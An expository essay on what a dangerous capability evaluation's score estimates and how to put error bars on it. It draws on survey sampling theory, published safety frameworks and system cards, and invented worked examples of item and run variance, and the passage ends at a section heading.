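# Which population a dangerous capability evaluation estimates

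## What does the score measure, and what is decided with it?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or coaching a novice through making a pathogen. The model's developer or an outside tester gives the model a set of tasks, scores its attempts and compares the score with a level fixed in advance. A score below that level supports the argument that the model is too weak to be dangerous in this respect, so the developer can release it without special protection. A score at or above that level calls for further action, such as added safeguards, a narrower release, a delay or a closer look. Most AI companies' published safety policies contain some version of this comparison, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

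A model that scores 45% on a dangerous capability evaluation has succeeded in 45% of its attempts at a particular set of tasks. The people deciding whether to release it usually care about other tasks as well, either ones that the test's developers could equally have written or ones that an attacker would actually try. How strong the 45% is as evidence about those other tasks, and how wide its error bar should be, depends on which collection of tasks the evaluator means it to describe.

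### From a feared harm to a number

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind gets from a feared harm to a score. The company starts with threat modelling, which means describing who might misuse a model, what they want, what the model would let them do and how much damage could follow. It uses that description to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which access to the model would make a malicious person significantly more able to cause severe harm than existing tools already do.

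Companies write these capability thresholds in words. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons describes a model that, in a set of reference scenarios, gives people with low to medium resources enough help to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, defined the threshold for automated AI research as a model that could do the whole job of a fully remote junior researcher at the company.

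No test measures either of those directly. One reason, as Shah and colleagues explain, is that the wording is abstract. If the worry is that a model could "meaningfully" increase an amateur's ability to do harm with a bioweapon, someone has to decide how much is meaningful and which weapons count before anyone can write a test. Ethics and cost are also obstacles. A laboratory cannot give amateurs a real pathogen to see how far they get with a chatbot, but it can check whether the chatbot helps them pass a multiple-choice exam on the subject.

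Evaluators use proxy tasks, which are safe and affordable to run and which they believe correlate closely with the capability they are worried about. Some are multiple-choice questions, some require free-form answers that human graders mark, and in others the model works as an agent, using software tools, on an activity that a real attack might require. Evaluators also run trials in which people attempt something difficult with the model's help, and measure how much further they get than they would without it. All of these methods rely heavily on the believed correlation. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposed framework for measuring how much AI helps people to do harm, warns that performance on proxy tasks does not always predict outcomes in real decisions, especially where a person and a model work together.

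In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) work through a similar chain with an example from cybersecurity, but start a step earlier, with the decision whether to allow the deployment of an AI system in one jurisdiction over the coming year. The threat is an insider, a software developer who works at a piece of critical infrastructure and has no background in cyberattack. The insider can already program and knows the site, so the model would add little there. The insider lacks the skill of lateral movement, which means getting from one machine on a network to other, more important ones while still being able to run malicious code. The resulting threshold is a model whose code achieves this and does damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time against the security products that the infrastructure actually uses. If the threat were an outsider, the test would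 need other tasks, such as researching the target from public sources, which the example leaves out because an insider doesn't need to do it.

The word "threshold" has two meanings. A capability threshold is a description of a dangerous ability, while a threshold, without the qualifier, is the score at which an evaluation triggers a safety decision. A model can meet one without meeting the other, as one of the tests of Claude Opus 4.5 illustrates. Anthropic's capability threshold was the ability to reliably complete most tasks that would take one of its entry-level software engineers two to eight hours. The test used 45 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real bug reports and fixes from Python projects, each estimated to take more than an hour. The score threshold was a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials. The model solved 21 problems, about 47%, and fell two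 short. A model that solved 23 would have reached the score threshold but might still fail at a six-hour job in an unfamiliar private codebase.

The consequences of crossing a threshold vary by company and by risk. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for deployment. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google can release it to outside users only after adding safeguards, judging the remaining risk acceptable and producing a safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that the deployment is safe). Google also sets lower "alert thresholds" to leave a margin between assessments.

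Developers' decisions in September 2026 ranged from releasing a model with safeguards to withholding one from the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company judged its newest model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Anthropic released the model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to vetted users. Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same judgement about another model and gave it the same biological safeguards as Fable, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld its most powerful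 model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being.

A score is seldom the only evidence in such decisions. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic also surveyed 18 of its own technical staff, none of whom thought the model had crossed the capability threshold for replacing a junior researcher. The company had reason to look beyond the benchmarks because it had based earlier rule-outs (findings that a model lies below a capability threshold) on automated tests, and this model had roughly reached the scores at which those tests can no longer support a rule-out. It scored 0.604 on one internal suite of research tasks, where the threshold was 0.6. In a separate virology trial, experts working with the model scored 1.97 times as high as a control group with only the internet, and a ratio above 2 would have been an important warning sign. The uncertainty in these results matters a good deal because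 they are so close to the thresholds.

### What the percentage is an estimate of

A few terms are needed to talk about that uncertainty. A test item is one task or question in an evaluation, and a run is one attempt by the model at one item. Language models usually produce their output partly at random, so a model can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next, and evaluators often pay for several runs per item. The score is then the share of successful runs, averaged over the items. (It also depends on the tools and prompts that the evaluators supply, sometimes enormously. Shah and colleagues cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved performance by up to twenty times. The statistics below take one such set-up as given.)

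The estimand is the quantity the evaluator wants the score to estimate. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times. A 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors to either side of the score, and roughly 95 of every 100 intervals computed from such repetitions would contain the estimand.

All of this depends on what "repeated" means. The evaluator could give the model the same items again or write a new set. With a new set, the score can change both because the model got lucky and because the new items happen to be easier.

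*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names two quantities that a test score could estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Plainer names for these are the fixed-item score and the population score.

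The usual formula for a standard error divides the standard deviation of the results across items by the square root of the number of items. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the publication, explains that this formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator who uses it without choosing an estimand is therefore implicitly choosing generalized accuracy. That choice can affect conclusions, because two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy while the same data show no significant difference in generalized accuracy.

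NIST's pair of estimands was made for benchmarks in general. A dangerous capability evaluation has a third candidate, because its purpose is to inform a judgement about harm:

- The items in the test. The estimand is the fixed-item score, and the population is complete: anybody with access to the test can list it. On this reading, Anthropic's 45 programming problems stand for 45 programming problems.
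- Further items that the same authors might have written, working from the same brief and the same sources and discarding faulty items by the same rules. The estimand is the population score. Nobody can list this population, since most of it does not exist.
- The tasks that a threat actor would attempt, or threat-relevant tasks for short. These are whatever a malicious user, or a misbehaving model acting by itself, would have to carry out to cause the harm in question. They do exist, or will, but the test's authors do not choose them and in some fields could never safely run them.

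Gekker and colleagues raise a question that touches all three. Suppose that a suite tests whether a model can find security flaws in software. There are too many distinct kinds of flaw to include them all, and details as small as coding style can change a model's success rate. How could anyone verify that the suite contains enough similar challenges that a model which fails them all is, with high probability, unable to find other flaws of that type? Gekker and colleagues offer advice on coverage and overlap, but no procedure for verifying this. An ordinary error bar helps with part of the problem at most. It can account for the uncertainty in generalizing from the test's items to more items by the same writers, but not in generalizing from there to the software that an attacker would choose.

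### Forty items and a threshold of 50%

An invented evaluation makes the choice concrete. It has 40 items, the model gets 10 runs at each, and the threshold is 50%. The results fall into three groups:

| Model's record on the item | Number of items | Successes per item | Successes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves it | 16 | 10 of 10 | 160 |
| Solves it half the time | 4 | 5 of 10 | 20 |
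| Never solves it | 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| All items | 40 | | 180 of 400 |

The invented model scores 180 out of 400, or 45%. A model with a 45% chance of success on each item could get the same score, so the average alone can't distinguish the two. Real tests also differ in how much results vary between items and between runs. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. One set consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models answered any given table problem more consistently than any given logic problem, but their performance varied more from one table problem to the next. The invented model shows an extreme version of the pattern in the table problems, with nearly all the variation between items and hardly any between runs.

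Whether this model is below the 50% threshold depends on what its score of 45% is meant to estimate. If the score describes only these 40 items, luck is unlikely to have kept the model below the threshold. The outcome is the same every time on 36 of them, so the total could reach 50% only if the model succeeded on all 40 of its runs at the other four. As an estimate for the kind of item that these authors write, 45% is much less secure. They could easily have written 18 items that the model always solves and 18 that it never does, instead of 16 and 20, and the same model would have scored exactly 50%. The 95% interval extends less than two points either side of the score for these 40 items, and about fifteen for items of that kind. If the decision is about an attacker, who will choose the targets and may need to succeed against only one, 45% may not be the right number to put an interval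 around.

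## Where does the randomness come from in design-based and model-based inference?

The authors wrote one set of 40 items and chose each one deliberately, but the wider of the two error bars on the invented model's 45% is calculated as if the items could have been different. It isn't obvious what could make the choice random, or where the probabilities behind that error bar come from.

Survey statisticians have argued since the 1930s about where the randomness in inference comes from. They typically want to know something about a finite population, such as the workers of a country, but can examine only some of its members. In design-based inference, the probabilities come only from the random selection of those members. In model-based inference, they come from an assumed statistical model of the outcomes.

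### Drawing from a list

In the 1920s the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had to decide which records of the 1921 census to keep, because the original forms were about to be destroyed. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages of seven known characteristics, such as the birth rate, matched those for all of Italy. But the chosen districts often matched Italy poorly on other characteristics.

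Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, used this case to argue for random selection. An estimate from a hand-picked sample is accurate only if certain assumptions about the population hold, and nobody can check those assumptions without examining most of the population. The estimate might still be very accurate, but Neyman attributed that to the investigator's intuition and good luck. The statistician also can't give it a valid margin of error, because without random selection there is "no room for probabilities, for standard errors".

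A Polish research institute followed Neyman's advice in a survey of workers. It divided the country into 113 strata (groups of similar areas) and drew 1,621 of 123,383 small districts at random from within them. The census figures that could have confirmed the results were not out yet, but Neyman could still calculate that actuarial tables based on the sample would be off by no more than 5%, with a 1% chance of being wrong. The paper reporting this calculation also introduced the term "confidence interval", and according to The Survey Statistician (2023), statisticians generally regard the paper as the starting point of modern sampling theory.

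The reasoning goes as follows. The population is a list of N units, and each unit has a fixed value, which the statistician learns only by examining it. The values are not random at all. What is random is which units end up in the sample. Each unit i has an inclusion probability, πᵢ, which is its chance of being selected, and the statistician knows this number because the statistician designed the procedure. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the estimator that works for any such procedure, even one that favours some units over others. It divides each sampled value yᵢ by that unit's inclusion probability:

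estimated average = (1/N) × (sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the sampled units)

A unit with a one in four chance of selection therefore counts four times. This weighting gives the right total on average. Over many repeated draws, unit i appears in a share πᵢ of the samples and contributes yᵢ/πᵢ each time, so its average contribution is πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ. These averages add up to the true total across all units. Gregoire (1998), in *Design-based and model-based inference in survey sampling*, stresses that this proof needs no assumption about how the values are distributed.

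An invented bank of four items illustrates the estimator. The model solves item A on 90% of runs, B on 60%, C on 30% and D never, so its average over the bank is 45%. The evaluator doesn't know these rates and can test only two items, running each often enough to measure its success rate precisely. C and D take more resources to run, so the evaluator tosses a coin to select them less often. On heads, the evaluator runs A and B. On tails, the evaluator picks one item at random from A and B and one from C and D. A and B therefore each have a three-in-four chance of inclusion, and C and D each have a one-in-four chance.

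| Items drawn | Chance of this draw | Plain average | Horvitz–Thompson estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/2 | 75% | 50% |
| A and C | 1/8 | 60% | 60% |
| A and D | 1/8 | 45% | 30% |
| B and C | 1/8 | 45% | 50% |
| B and D | 1/8 | 30% | 20% |
| Average over all draws | | 60% | 45% |

The plain average is too high by 15 points in the long run, because the coin favours the items that the model finds easy. With a threshold of 50%, that would put the model on the wrong side. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate averages exactly 45%, although no single draw produces that number and one of them produces 20%. Its standard error is about 12 points. (An evaluator who sees only one draw has to estimate the standard error as well. This design doesn't allow an unbiased estimate of it, because C and D can never turn up together.)

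A language model's result on an item varies between runs, so it is not quite a fixed value. Survey statisticians face the same problem because people may answer a question differently on different days. Rao (2011), in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*, describes how Morris Hansen and others in the early 1950s split the variance of an estimate into a part that comes from sampling people and parts that come from errors in their responses. An evaluator can likewise treat the model's long-run success rate on an item as the fixed value and the variation between runs as response error. Both schools can accept that the runs are random, but they disagree about the choice of items.

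### Predicting what nobody observed

Once we have measured the sampled units, the only remaining uncertainty is about the units we didn't sample, so estimating a population's average amounts to predicting their values. Richard Royall built a theory of surveys on this observation in 1970.

Royall, in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, illustrates model-based inference with data on 32 American hospitals. He knows how many beds each one has and how many patients it discharged in June 1968, and the sample as a whole had 3.1 discharges per bed. A hospital outside the sample with 400 beds therefore probably discharged about 1,240 patients. He estimates the national total by adding such predictions for every unobserved hospital to the known discharges from the 32.

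Royall needs a model to put an error bar on that total. He treats each hospital's number of discharges as a random variable whose mean and variance are both proportional to its number of beds, and he assumes no correlation between hospitals. The randomness is in the discharges, and the calculation doesn't depend on how the 32 hospitals were chosen. Statisticians often think of such a model as a superpopulation, a hypothetical and usually infinite population from which the actual units are assumed to have been drawn.

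The inference depends on whether the same model applies to hospitals inside and outside the sample. Royall says that if the unobserved hospitals were all in France, nobody should apply the figure of 3.1 to them. This would be just as true if a fair lottery had left out the French hospitals by chance.

In the four-item bank, suppose the coin lands on heads. The evaluator observes success rates of 90% on A and 60% on B, and needs predictions for C and D. A statistical model that gives all four items the same expected success rate predicts 75% for C and D, and so 75% for the whole bank. If the evaluator also knows that skilled people need one, two, three and four hours for the four items, and assumes that the AI model's success rate falls in a straight line as the hours go up, the prediction is 30% for C and zero for D, which makes the average 45%. The straight line is true of these invented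 items, but two observations could not have confirmed it. For the same draw, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator gives 50% without assuming anything about C and D.

### What the two schools hold against each other

The best-known criticism of model-based inference came from Hansen, Madow and Tepping in 1983. According to Rao's summary, even small departures from the assumed model can cause serious problems when the sample is large. A variation on the hospital example shows how this happens, even though large samples usually help.

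Suppose every hospital discharges 50 patients whatever its size, plus three for each bed. The average hospital has 300 beds, so the true average is 950 discharges. Royall's model leaves out the constant 50 and implies that the largest hospitals make the most precise sample, so a statistician who uses it picks large ones, with 450 beds on average. These discharge an average of 1,400 patients, or 3.11 per bed, which gives an estimate of 933 for the average hospital. In a small sample with a standard error of 50, an error of 17 patients hardly matters. With a hundred times as many hospitals, the standard error falls to 5, but the error of 17 remains. The 95% interval then runs from about 923 to 943, which excludes the true average.

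Royall says that a large enough sample would show his model to be false, so he recommends balancing the sample to match the population. In this example, the error disappears if the sampled hospitals average 300 beds, as the population does. Balancing on the square of the number of beds also protects against a curved relationship. If the model were exactly right, a balanced sample would be less precise than a sample of the biggest hospitals, but Royall thinks this loss of precision is often worth accepting. Balance protects only against the departures that the statistician thought of, as with Gini and Galvani's 29 districts, which were balanced on seven characteristics.

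Critics of design-based inference object that it evaluates an estimate using samples that were never drawn. Suppose a random draw happens to produce mostly large hospitals. Anyone with a list of bed numbers can see that their average is too high for the country. The estimate is still unbiased by the design-based definition, because other possible draws would have produced small hospitals. Gregoire quotes the statistician Jaroslav Hájek asking what relevance such samples have when we know that they were not drawn.

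Gregoire illustrates the difference numerically with an artificial population of four units, each with a known size and a value to be estimated. Each sample contains two units, so there are six possible samples. In design-based theory, the estimator has a single variance, which averages over all six. Under the model that generated the data, each sample has its own variance, and the variance for the two smallest units is nearly three times that for the two largest. The design-based variance doesn't show this difference, which would matter to a statistician who had drawn the two smallest units.

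In practice, most statistical agencies use both approaches. One common method, model-assisted estimation, uses a model to predict a value for every unit on the list, then corrects the average prediction by the average error found in a random sample. A better model makes the estimate more precise, but even with a bad model, random selection keeps the estimate close to the truth if the sample is large.

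Little (2012), in *Calibrated Bayes, an Alternative Inferential Paradigm for Official Statistics*, considers it incoherent that agencies rely on random selection for averages from large samples but switch to models for small areas or missing answers. Little, then head of research at the US Census Bureau, called this "inferential schizophrenia". In his alternative, calibrated Bayes, the statistician always draws conclusions from a Bayesian model, which starts with a probability distribution over the unknown quantities and updates it with the data. But the statistician chooses the model by a design-based test, which is that its 95% intervals should contain the truth about 95% of the time if someone repeated the sampling many times. To pass, the model generally has to include the features of the sampling design, such as strata and clusters, and to start from weak prior assumptions.

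The two schools can then reach the same interval. Little's example is a population divided into strata, with a random sample from each. If the variances within the strata are known and the prior is flat, the Bayesian interval for the population average is identical to the standard design-based one. The intervals differ when the variances are unknown and some strata contribute only a few units. The standard interval then contains the true average less often than it should, and the Bayesian interval does better because it allows for the uncertainty in the variances. This makes the Bayesian interval attractive for AI tests, which often have a few dozen items. Calibration is still defined by repeated sampling, so testing for it requires a sampling procedure that somebody could repeat.

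### The target and the source of probability

Design-based inference is often used for finite populations and model-based inference for infinite ones, but neither pairing is required. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) compares prediction-powered inference, a recent machine-learning method for combining many machine predictions with a few human labels, with a survey estimator from the 1970s. The formulas for the estimate are identical, but the methods differ in the source of the randomness and in the target, which the paper lists separately. Survey statisticians use random selection to estimate the average of a finite list, while machine-learning researchers assume a superpopulation and estimate its average.

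But these are answers to separate questions, and an evaluator can combine them in any of four ways:

| | Probability from random selection | Probability from an assumed model |
|---|---|---|
| **Target is a finite list** | Draw 40 items at random from a bank of 400 | Run 40 items from the bank and predict the other 360 from their difficulty |
| **Target is a larger population** | Draw 40 items at random from a procedure that can generate far more than anyone could list | Treat 40 handwritten items as if they had come from a hypothetical population |

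Royall's hospitals belong in the top right. He uses a model throughout, but his target is the total for a definite set of hospitals, so observing all of them would leave nothing to predict. The bottom left needs a sampling frame, which is a list or generating procedure from which someone can select items with known probability. The frame must actually exist, though it can be very large.

The two sources of probability can also work in sequence, with a superpopulation generating a finite population and a random draw then selecting the sample from it. *On the two-phase framework for joint model and design-based inference* (2005) and *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) both set out the mathematics. If an evaluator draws 40 items at random from a bank of 400, the draw justifies inference from the 40 to the 400. But inference from the 400 to all the items that might have been in the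 bank requires an assumption that the draw does not support.

The right target depends on what the statistician wants to know. In Gregoire's example of soil temperature after logging, a forester interested in one clearing wants the average for that clearing, while a forester comparing logging methods wants the average that a method tends to produce across clearings.

People often pick a target without noticing. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (2017) criticises this habit in the social sciences, where researchers who use the standard formulas implicitly target a superpopulation, even if it is hard to say what that superpopulation would be. Mozer thinks either target can be sensible but that the choice "should be intentional rather than implicit".

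### Nobody drew the test items

The first difficulty with AI tests is that their items are rarely drawn at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 43% included handwritten items, 43% included items from existing benchmarks and 31% included items generated by language models (many used more than one source). Only 17% used any random sampling, and 7% used only random sampling. More than half used what Bean and colleagues call targeted sampling, which means mapping out a space of tasks and choosing items strategically within it. This is a sensible way to cover a subject, and it is roughly how Gini and Galvani chose their districts.

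These were academic benchmarks, and dangerous capability evaluations may differ. But their items seem unlikely to be selected more randomly, because specialists who write tests of virology knowledge or network intrusion choose items they think are good.

Without a random draw, there are no inclusion probabilities. Nobody knows the chance that an author would think of a particular puzzle about a badly configured server, and it isn't clear that such a chance exists. Tasks that would never have occurred to the author had zero chance of inclusion, and no weight in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator can make up for them. Gregoire notes that when someone picks a sample on purpose, the design-based distribution of possible estimates contains only the estimate obtained. An evaluator can still use design-based reasoning for the items in the test, which were all certain to be included, but this yields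 the fixed-item score, whose only uncertainty comes from random variation between runs.

Economists face the same problem. Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, point out that the design-based literature presupposes a known randomization, which is plausible for experiments and planned surveys but often doubtful elsewhere. A statistician could invent the missing probabilities by modelling how the units were selected. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* describes this as pretending to have a probability sample. This is reasonable when there are data on who gets selected, as there may be for an online poll. I know of no such data on what test authors think of, so this option is not available for now.

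The remaining source of randomness is a model, and the one behind current practice comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), written at Anthropic. Some developers and testing tools were already reporting standard errors, but Miller gave evaluators an explicit justification for them and a set of formulas. He asks the reader to suppose that the questions in a test "were drawn at random from a (hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population of questions". He doesn't offer, or claim to have, evidence that this happened. He makes the assumption so that an evaluator can study the underlying skill rather than just performance on those particular questions.

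Once an evaluator grants this assumption, the usual formula for the standard error applies. In the invented 40-item evaluation, the item scores have a variance of about 0.228. Dividing by 40 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 7.6 percentage points, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives the interval of about fifteen points either side. Miller also splits the variance into a between-item part, which is the variation across items in the model's chance of success, and a within-item part, which is the variation across repeated runs of the same item. More runs reduce only the within-item part, so the evaluator needs more items to reduce the contribution of the between-item part.

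The standard error depends on which random draw we suppose took place, as one of Miller's examples shows. DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. If each question counts as a separate random draw, an Anthropic model's score has a standard error of 0.44 points. But a model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together, and it is more natural to suppose that the passages were drawn at random, each with all its questions. The standard error is then 1.34, three times as large, for the same answers. Miller recommends the larger figure, and he is surely right, but his choice rests on which imaginary draw is more realistic, because there is no record of an actual draw that could settle the question.

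By Royall's standards, the method is still legitimate. It is ordinary model-based inference with a very simple model, and an evaluator who wants to say anything about items outside the test has to assume something. But the method's assumption doesn't specify the population. If the 40 items are all puzzles from hacking competitions, the population might be further puzzles by the same people, competition puzzles generally, or every hacking task a person could set. The formula gives fifteen points in each case, because its only inputs are the 40 item scores.

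## What happens to the error bar when every item has been run?

An evaluator who has run all 40 items in a test has none left to sample. The narrower error bar on the hypothetical model's 45% score therefore reflects only chance variation between runs. The wider error bar, which applies to all items of that kind, comes from a formula with one extra term.

### Variance from runs and variance from items

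Suppose a test has n items and the model gets K runs at each. The model solves item i with probability pᵢ. A run scores either 1 or 0, so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is zero for an item that the model always or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 for an item that the model solves half the time. Averaging K independent runs divides the variance by K. The score then averages n items, so its variance is the sum of their variances divided by n²:

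variance around the fixed-item score = W/(nK)

The within-item variance, W, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the items. Differences in difficulty between items don't add to the error bar, because every repetition of the test uses the same items.

For the population score, a repetition would also use new items. The law of total variance deals with results that depend on two random steps, in this case the choice of items and then the runs. It starts with the variance that the runs produce for a given set of items, averaged over all the sets that could have come up, which is W/(nK) again. To this it adds the variance between sets in the score that the model would get with unlimited runs. That score is an average of n values of pᵢ. If the items are independent draws from a population in which pᵢ has variance B (the between-item variance), the average has variance B/n. So:

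variance around the population score = B/n + W/(nK)

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls B/n the data noise and W/(nK) the prediction noise. K divides only W, so adding runs cannot reduce B/n.

In the invented 40-item evaluation, the four items that the model solves half the time contribute 0.25 each to the within-item variance and the other 36 contribute nothing, so W is 1/40, or 0.025. The item scores have a variance of 0.228, but W/K = 0.0025 of that is luck in the runs, which leaves about 0.226 for B. The standard errors, in percentage points, depend on the number of runs as follows:

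| Runs per item | Around the fixed-item score | Around the population score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 7.5 |

Increasing the number of runs a hundredfold cuts the fixed-item error to a tenth but reduces the population error by only 5%. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls 1 + W/B the variance ceiling, because it is the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance around the population score. For the invented model, the ceiling is 1.11.

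Zhou and colleagues work out the best number of runs per item for estimating the population score on a fixed budget. It is the square root of [(W/B) × (cost of a new item/cost of a run)]. For the invented model, ten runs per item would be best only if writing and checking a new item cost about 900 times as much as a run. For the fixed-item score, only more runs can reduce the error, because new items would change the target.

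Running each item more than once also lets the evaluator estimate the standard error around the fixed-item score. Suppose a model gets one run at each of 40 items and solves 18. It may have a 45% chance on every item, in which case that standard error is 7.9 points, or it may always solve those 18 and never the others, in which case it is zero. One run per item can't distinguish these cases. The evaluator can still put an error bar on the population score, because the observed variance between item scores already contains both parts of the variance. Zhou and colleagues find that two or three runs per item are enough to estimate the parts separately. With so few runs, the observed success rates understate W, and multiplying by K/(K − 1) removes the bias. In the 40-item example, this raises the fixed-item standard error only from 0.79 to 0.83 points.

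Some benchmark developers skip the item-level results and instead run the whole test several times and report how much the total score varies. This measures prediction noise alone, and Wang considers it incorrect as a general-purpose confidence interval because it ignores the choice of items. Prediction noise is the right quantity for a fixed-item score, but this method estimates it very imprecisely. In Wang's simulation of 100 items with five runs each, the estimate based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on item-level results.

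The item-level estimate assumes that luck on one item is independent of luck on another. If a tool breaks during one pass through the test, many scores drop together, and W/(nK) doesn't account for this. Comparing the total scores from different passes would reveal it.

### Drawing 40 items from a bank of 60

Suppose the evaluator drew the 40 items at random from an item bank of 60 and wants the model's average over the whole bank. Apart from luck in the runs, the evaluator knows 40 of the 60 values, so B/n overstates the uncertainty. The finite population correction adjusts for this.

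The correction arises because draws without replacement aren't independent. Drawing an easy item leaves a slightly harder bank behind. Let V be the variance of pᵢ for a single random draw from a bank of N items, and let C be the covariance between any two draws. The average of n draws then has variance

[nV + n(n − 1)C]/n²

To find C, imagine drawing the entire bank. The total is the same whatever order the items come in, so its variance is zero. This means that NV + N(N − 1)C = 0, and so C = −V/(N − 1). Putting this into the formula gives

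variance of the average = (V/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1)

V divides the sum of squared deviations by N. Defining B for the bank with N − 1 as the divisor instead makes V equal to B(N − 1)/N, and the formula becomes

variance of the average = (1 − n/N) × B/n

Textbooks use both versions, and *Unifying Design-Based and Model-Based Sampling Theory* (O'Neill, 2024) shows that they agree when each is used with its own definition of the variance.

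The bank of four items with success rates of 90%, 60%, 30% and zero provides a check. If every pair of items is equally likely to be drawn, the six possible averages are 75%, 60%, 45%, 45%, 30% and 15%, and their variance is 0.0375. B for this bank is 0.15, and half of 0.15/2 is also 0.0375.

The correction multiplies the standard error by the square root of 1 − n/N, where n is the number of items run and N is the number in the bank, so it matters little when the sample is a small fraction of the bank. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which uses it to compare results on part of a benchmark, calculates a reduction of 5% when the sample is a tenth of the bank and 29% when it is half. If the evaluator runs the whole bank, the between-item part of the standard error is zero.

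The within-item part does not shrink in the same way, because a second pass through the whole bank would still give a slightly different score. The full variance around the bank's average is therefore

(1 − n/N) × B/n + W/(nK)

Survey statisticians call this two-stage sampling, with items as the first stage and runs as the second. The course notes *Two-Stage Cluster Sampling Variance Derivation* derive the variance by conditioning on which first-stage units were sampled.

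An evaluator can easily apply the correction too broadly, because multiplying the whole ordinary standard error by the square root of 1 − n/N also shrinks the part due to chance in the runs. In a post to a mailing list for users of the statistics program Stata, Jeff (2003) compared the possible estimators. Applying the correction to everything understates the variance, by W/(NK) in this notation. Leaving the correction out overstates the variance, but Jeff recommended that over applying it to everything. The understatement is most obvious when the sample is the whole bank. If the invented model had one run at each of 60 items, with the same W, the fully corrected standard error would be zero, but the actual one would be about two points.

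The correction can apply without a random draw. O'Neill derives it both from random selection out of a fixed bank and from a model in which the bank's values are independent draws from a superpopulation, and gets the same interval for the bank's average. The correction applies either way because the target is finite, as it was for Royall's hospitals. But without a random draw, the model has to hold. If the evaluator ran the 40 cheapest items and the other 20 are harder, neither derivation covers the case.

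### Why the correction doesn't reach a superpopulation

Running the rest of the bank settles the bank's average, but the bank itself may be easier or harder than the population it supposedly came from. The error in a score drawn from a bank has two parts:

score − population average = (score − bank average) + (bank average − population average)

The correction applies only to the first bracket. The second has variance B/N, since the bank's average is an average of N independent draws, and the two brackets are uncorrelated. Adding the between-item variances gives

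(1 − n/N) × B/n + B/N = B/n

The bank's size, N, cancels out when the two terms are added. With 40 items drawn from a bank of 60, (1 − n/N) × B/n is about 19 squared percentage points and B/N is about 38. They add up to about 56, the same as the uncorrected formula gives. If the bank has only the 40 items in the test, the first term is zero and the second is about 56.

Suppose one team writes 60 items and runs a random 40, while another writes 40 and runs them all. Each has seen the model attempt 40 items of the same kind, so each knows equally much about further items of that kind. The second team can report a much narrower interval by treating its 40 items as the whole population, but that interval is valid only for those 40 items.

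For the invented model's score of 45%, the intervals under the normal approximation are:

| What the 45% is meant to estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The score on these 40 items | 0.8 points | 43.5% to 46.5% |
| The score on a bank of 60, from which the 40 are a random draw | 4.4 points | 36% to 54% |
| The score on a superpopulation of such items | 7.6 points | 30% to 60% |
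| None of these (all 400 runs pooled as if independent) | 2.5 points | 40% to 49.9% |

The last row treats the 400 results as coin tosses, each with a variance of 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25, which is roughly B + W. Dividing by 400 gives (B + W)/(nK). But the formula for the fixed-item score shouldn't include B, and the one for the population score should divide B by 40. The pooled interval is therefore about three times too wide for these 40 items and three times too narrow for the superpopulation. Its upper end is just below the 50% threshold. The pooled interval would be right for a test with 400 items and one run of each.

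Zhou and colleagues show how to predict how much pooling will understate the error around the population score. Let ρ be the share of the total variance that lies between items, B/(B + W). The pooled interval is too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (K − 1)ρ). Here ρ is 0.9 and K is 10, so the factor is 3.0. If all items were equally difficult for the model, ρ would be zero and pooling would not understate the error. When repeated runs of each item always give the same result, ρ is 1 and ten runs provide no more information than one.

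### How far to trust the normal approximation

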